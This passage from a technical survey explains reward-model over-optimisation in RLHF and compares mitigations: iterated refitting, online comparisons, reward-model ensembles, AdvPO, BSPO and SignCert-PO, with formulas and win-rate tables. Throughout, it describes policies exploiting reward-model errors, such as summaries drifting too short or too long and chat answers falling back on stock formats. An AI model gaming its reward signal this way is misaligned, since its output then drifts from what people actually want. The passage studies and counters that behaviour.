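New comparisons can correct a reward model, but a policy that has already exploited the old one may not recover. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since a policy that has stopped producing varied answers has little to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

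The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small gap between the surrogate and gold scores remained. Ideally, the process would reach a stable reward model, one that wouldn't change if the developer refitted it to answers from the policy trained on it. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the earlier two-action example, raising the score of the endless state from 0.110 to 0.112 changes the best policy from always ending to always continuing.

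### Updating after every batch

More frequent updates give the policy less time to exploit an outdated reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared update schedules for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, periodic RLHF retrained both models after every 25,600 comparisons, and online RLHF updated both after every 64. A fourth version also chose which answers to compare. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

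Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues found experimentally that a small constant $\epsilon$ prevented this. They weight each answer's gradient by $p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the answer beats its partner. The constant can change the expected update because the algorithm also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 sampled answers. With only plain samples from the policy, it would cancel from the expected gradient like any other baseline.

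To choose comparisons, the fourth version adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each pair of networks gives its own estimate of which answer people would prefer. The algorithm picks the two answers, out of 16, on which these estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

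The feedback in these experiments was simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the comparisons and also judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether the policy learned to exploit that model's errors. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones. They base this on extending a two-parameter curve to 5,000 times the size of the largest offline run.

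Repeated refitting also takes a lot of computation. A developer who refits from scratch on all the data so far after each round will have processed ten rounds' worth of comparisons after four equal rounds, and the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the running time of an earlier online algorithm as order $T^2 \log T$ over $T$ rounds, with storage proportional to $T$. Incremental updates like those of Asghari and colleagues avoid refitting from scratch, but they need annotators throughout the run.

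### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds tend to agree on familiar answers and disagree on unusual ones. Their disagreement can therefore warn of errors without new labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five such models and combined their scores in three ways:

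$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r̂_i, \qquad \min_i r̂_i, \qquad \bar{r} - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i(r̂_i).$$

If five reward models score an answer 4, 1, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 1, the minimum is −1 and the variance-penalised mean with $\lambda = 0.5$ is −0.4. If all five wrongly score an answer 3, all three methods return 3.

Bradley–Terry leaves a constant undetermined in each prompt's scores. This constant cancels from a single model's advantages, but it can distort the minimum over an ensemble. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each compared pair near zero.

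Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in one version, mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the penalised mean led to over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it unless Coste and colleagues also used a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

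### Errors that ensemble members share

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all members share and an independent part of its own. Averaging $k$ models leaves an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{shared part}) + \tfrac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{own part}).$$

If the two parts have equal variance, five models reduce the total by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. The variance penalty doesn't help with the shared part either, because it is the same in every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: as the ensemble grows, training converges to the policy that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

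Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models agree with one another. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summarization, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to give too high a score to each other's top-ranked answers. The reward models also disagreed more as RLHF proceeded.

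Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and that both worked better than single models. But neither prevented errors that all members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and chat answers relied on stock formats. New pretraining seeds probably can't remove errors that every member learns from the same labels. Coste and colleagues got more favourable results, but they used labels from a gold model instead of the human annotations that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

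### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles require extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO to avoid this overhead. As Ono and colleagues describe it, AdvPO calculates how well the reward model's training data determine each direction in the final layer's features, then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward within the resulting confidence region. This is close to the pessimism of the theoretical methods, but it requires the original training data, which may be unavailable for a reward model from another developer.

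Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which Juntao Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes how the reward model is trained. Ono and colleagues say it aims to keep updates within the range of answers that the data-collecting policy would give.

Ono and colleagues' own method, sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), needs neither extra reward models nor the training data. It discounts doubtful advantages, using the earlier ratio for how easily a sign could change. To derive that ratio, write the reward model as $r̂(x,y) = v \cdot h(x,y) + b$, where $h$ is the last hidden layer and $v$ is the final layer's weights. In a group of answers with average features $\bar{h}$, the Dr. GRPO advantage is

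$$\hat{A}_j = v \cdot (h_j - \bar{h}).$$

Changing $v$ to $v + u$ adds $u \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$ to the advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|u\|\,\|h_j - \bar{h}\|$ in size, and it reaches that size when $u$ is parallel to $h_j - \bar{h}$. The sign is therefore safe until the change reaches

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|\hat{A}_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}.$$

SignCert-PO assumes the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ for each answer separately, which replaces the advantage with $\hat{A}_j(1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j)$.

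Take the earlier group in which the reward model badly overrates the worst of four answers, and suppose that all four feature vectors are at distance 1 from their average. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the advantages become:

| True reward | True reward minus group mean | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | +1.8 | +1.3 |

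The best answer's advantage regains the correct sign, but the overrated answer keeps a large positive advantage. The radius $\Delta_j$ measures how sensitive a sign is, not whether it is correct, so a wrong sign with low sensitivity can remain.

The method sets $\varepsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch. At a quantile of 0.4, it reverses the signs of 40% of the advantages and shrinks the rest. An answer just below the group average therefore becomes more likely, whereas a pessimistic reward would usually lower its score further. The method treats every direction in the final layer as equally uncertain because it doesn't use the training data that could distinguish them.

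The radius is exact only for changes to the final layer. Smaller changes elsewhere in the reward model can flip a sign. Still, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to all the parameters. Most of the benefit seems to come from discounting answers with scores close to the average. When Ono and colleagues ignored the feature distances and used only the size of the advantage, the win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr. GRPO.

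### Measured sign errors and win rates

While training Pythia 1B to write summaries, Ono and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate advantages with those of the gold model's advantages. The share of wrong signs grew steadily under Dr. GRPO and stayed substantially lower under SignCert-PO. The reward model's accuracy in ranking the policy's own summaries averaged 52.9% over training with Dr. GRPO and 62.8% with SignCert-PO at its best setting. SignCert-PO doesn't retrain the reward model, so the difference comes from which summaries the policy learned to write.

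They then compared the methods in six settings, using an ensemble of three reward models with an uncertainty penalty. The win rates are against the datasets' reference answers:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B | Chat, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
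| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The exception is summarization with Qwen 1.5B, where BSPO leads by 12.3 points and SignCert-PO is no better than Dr. GRPO. The margins for Qwen 3B are small compared with the variation between seeds, and several of the ensemble and BSPO results come from single runs.

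SignCert-PO's large gain on Pythia 1B comes mainly from avoiding late collapse. Dr. GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have closed most of the final difference, but finding the peak requires some measurement of the true reward. The methods ranked the same on Pythia 1B when Gemma-3-27B, a model from a different family, judged the answers.

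SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had the higher gold reward.

The ensemble result for Pythia 1B is lower than before training, in sharp contrast to Coste and colleagues' findings. The small size of the reward models doesn't explain it, since replacing the 410-million-parameter members with 1-billion-parameter ones gave 5.9%. The two studies differ in task, training data and ensemble size, and neither isolates the cause.

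### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Error it can reduce | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Old comparisons, reference probabilities, refitting | Poor fit on answers the policy now favours | Whatever the old labels don't reveal |
| New comparisons | Annotators during training, refitting | Errors that annotators can see in current answers | Annotators' own errors |
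| Ensemble | Several reward models | Errors that differ between members | Shared errors |
| AdvPO | The reward model's training data | Errors where the data say little | Errors the features can't express |
| BSPO | Changed reward-model training | Errors on answers far from the data | Errors on familiar answers |
| SignCert-PO | Final-layer features of the current answers | Damage from doubtful signs | Confident errors |

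OCRM and collecting new comparisons are meant to reduce the advantage gap by making the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers. The uncertainty methods mostly limit how much the gap affects the policy. On Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO both took about 7.5 seconds per step, compared with 9.9 for BSPO and 10.9 for AdvPO.

These approaches act at different stages, so developers can combine them. On summaries with Pythia 1B, adding OCRM to Dr. GRPO raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. SignCert-PO alone reached 60.0%, and SignCert-PO with OCRM reached 62.3%. The runs with OCRM used a single seed, so the 2.3-point difference may be noise. Ono and colleagues describe OCRM as retraining on the policy's new answers, whereas the original method reuses old comparisons, so it isn't clear that they tested the same procedure.

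Choosing the settings is harder than supplying the extra computation. Ono and colleagues selected every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. For Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's win rate was 20.3% at a quantile of 0.1 and 60.0% at 0.4. For Qwen 1.5B, the best quantile was 0.1, and 0.4 gave 60.1%, below Dr. GRPO's 66.9%. SignCert-PO also did worse than Dr. GRPO when the reward model for Pythia 1B was trained on 2.3 million comparisons and overfitted. Dr. GRPO's win rate was then 64.1%, and SignCert-PO's was at most 56.1% across the six quantiles tested. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgements of the trained policies to choose the settings.
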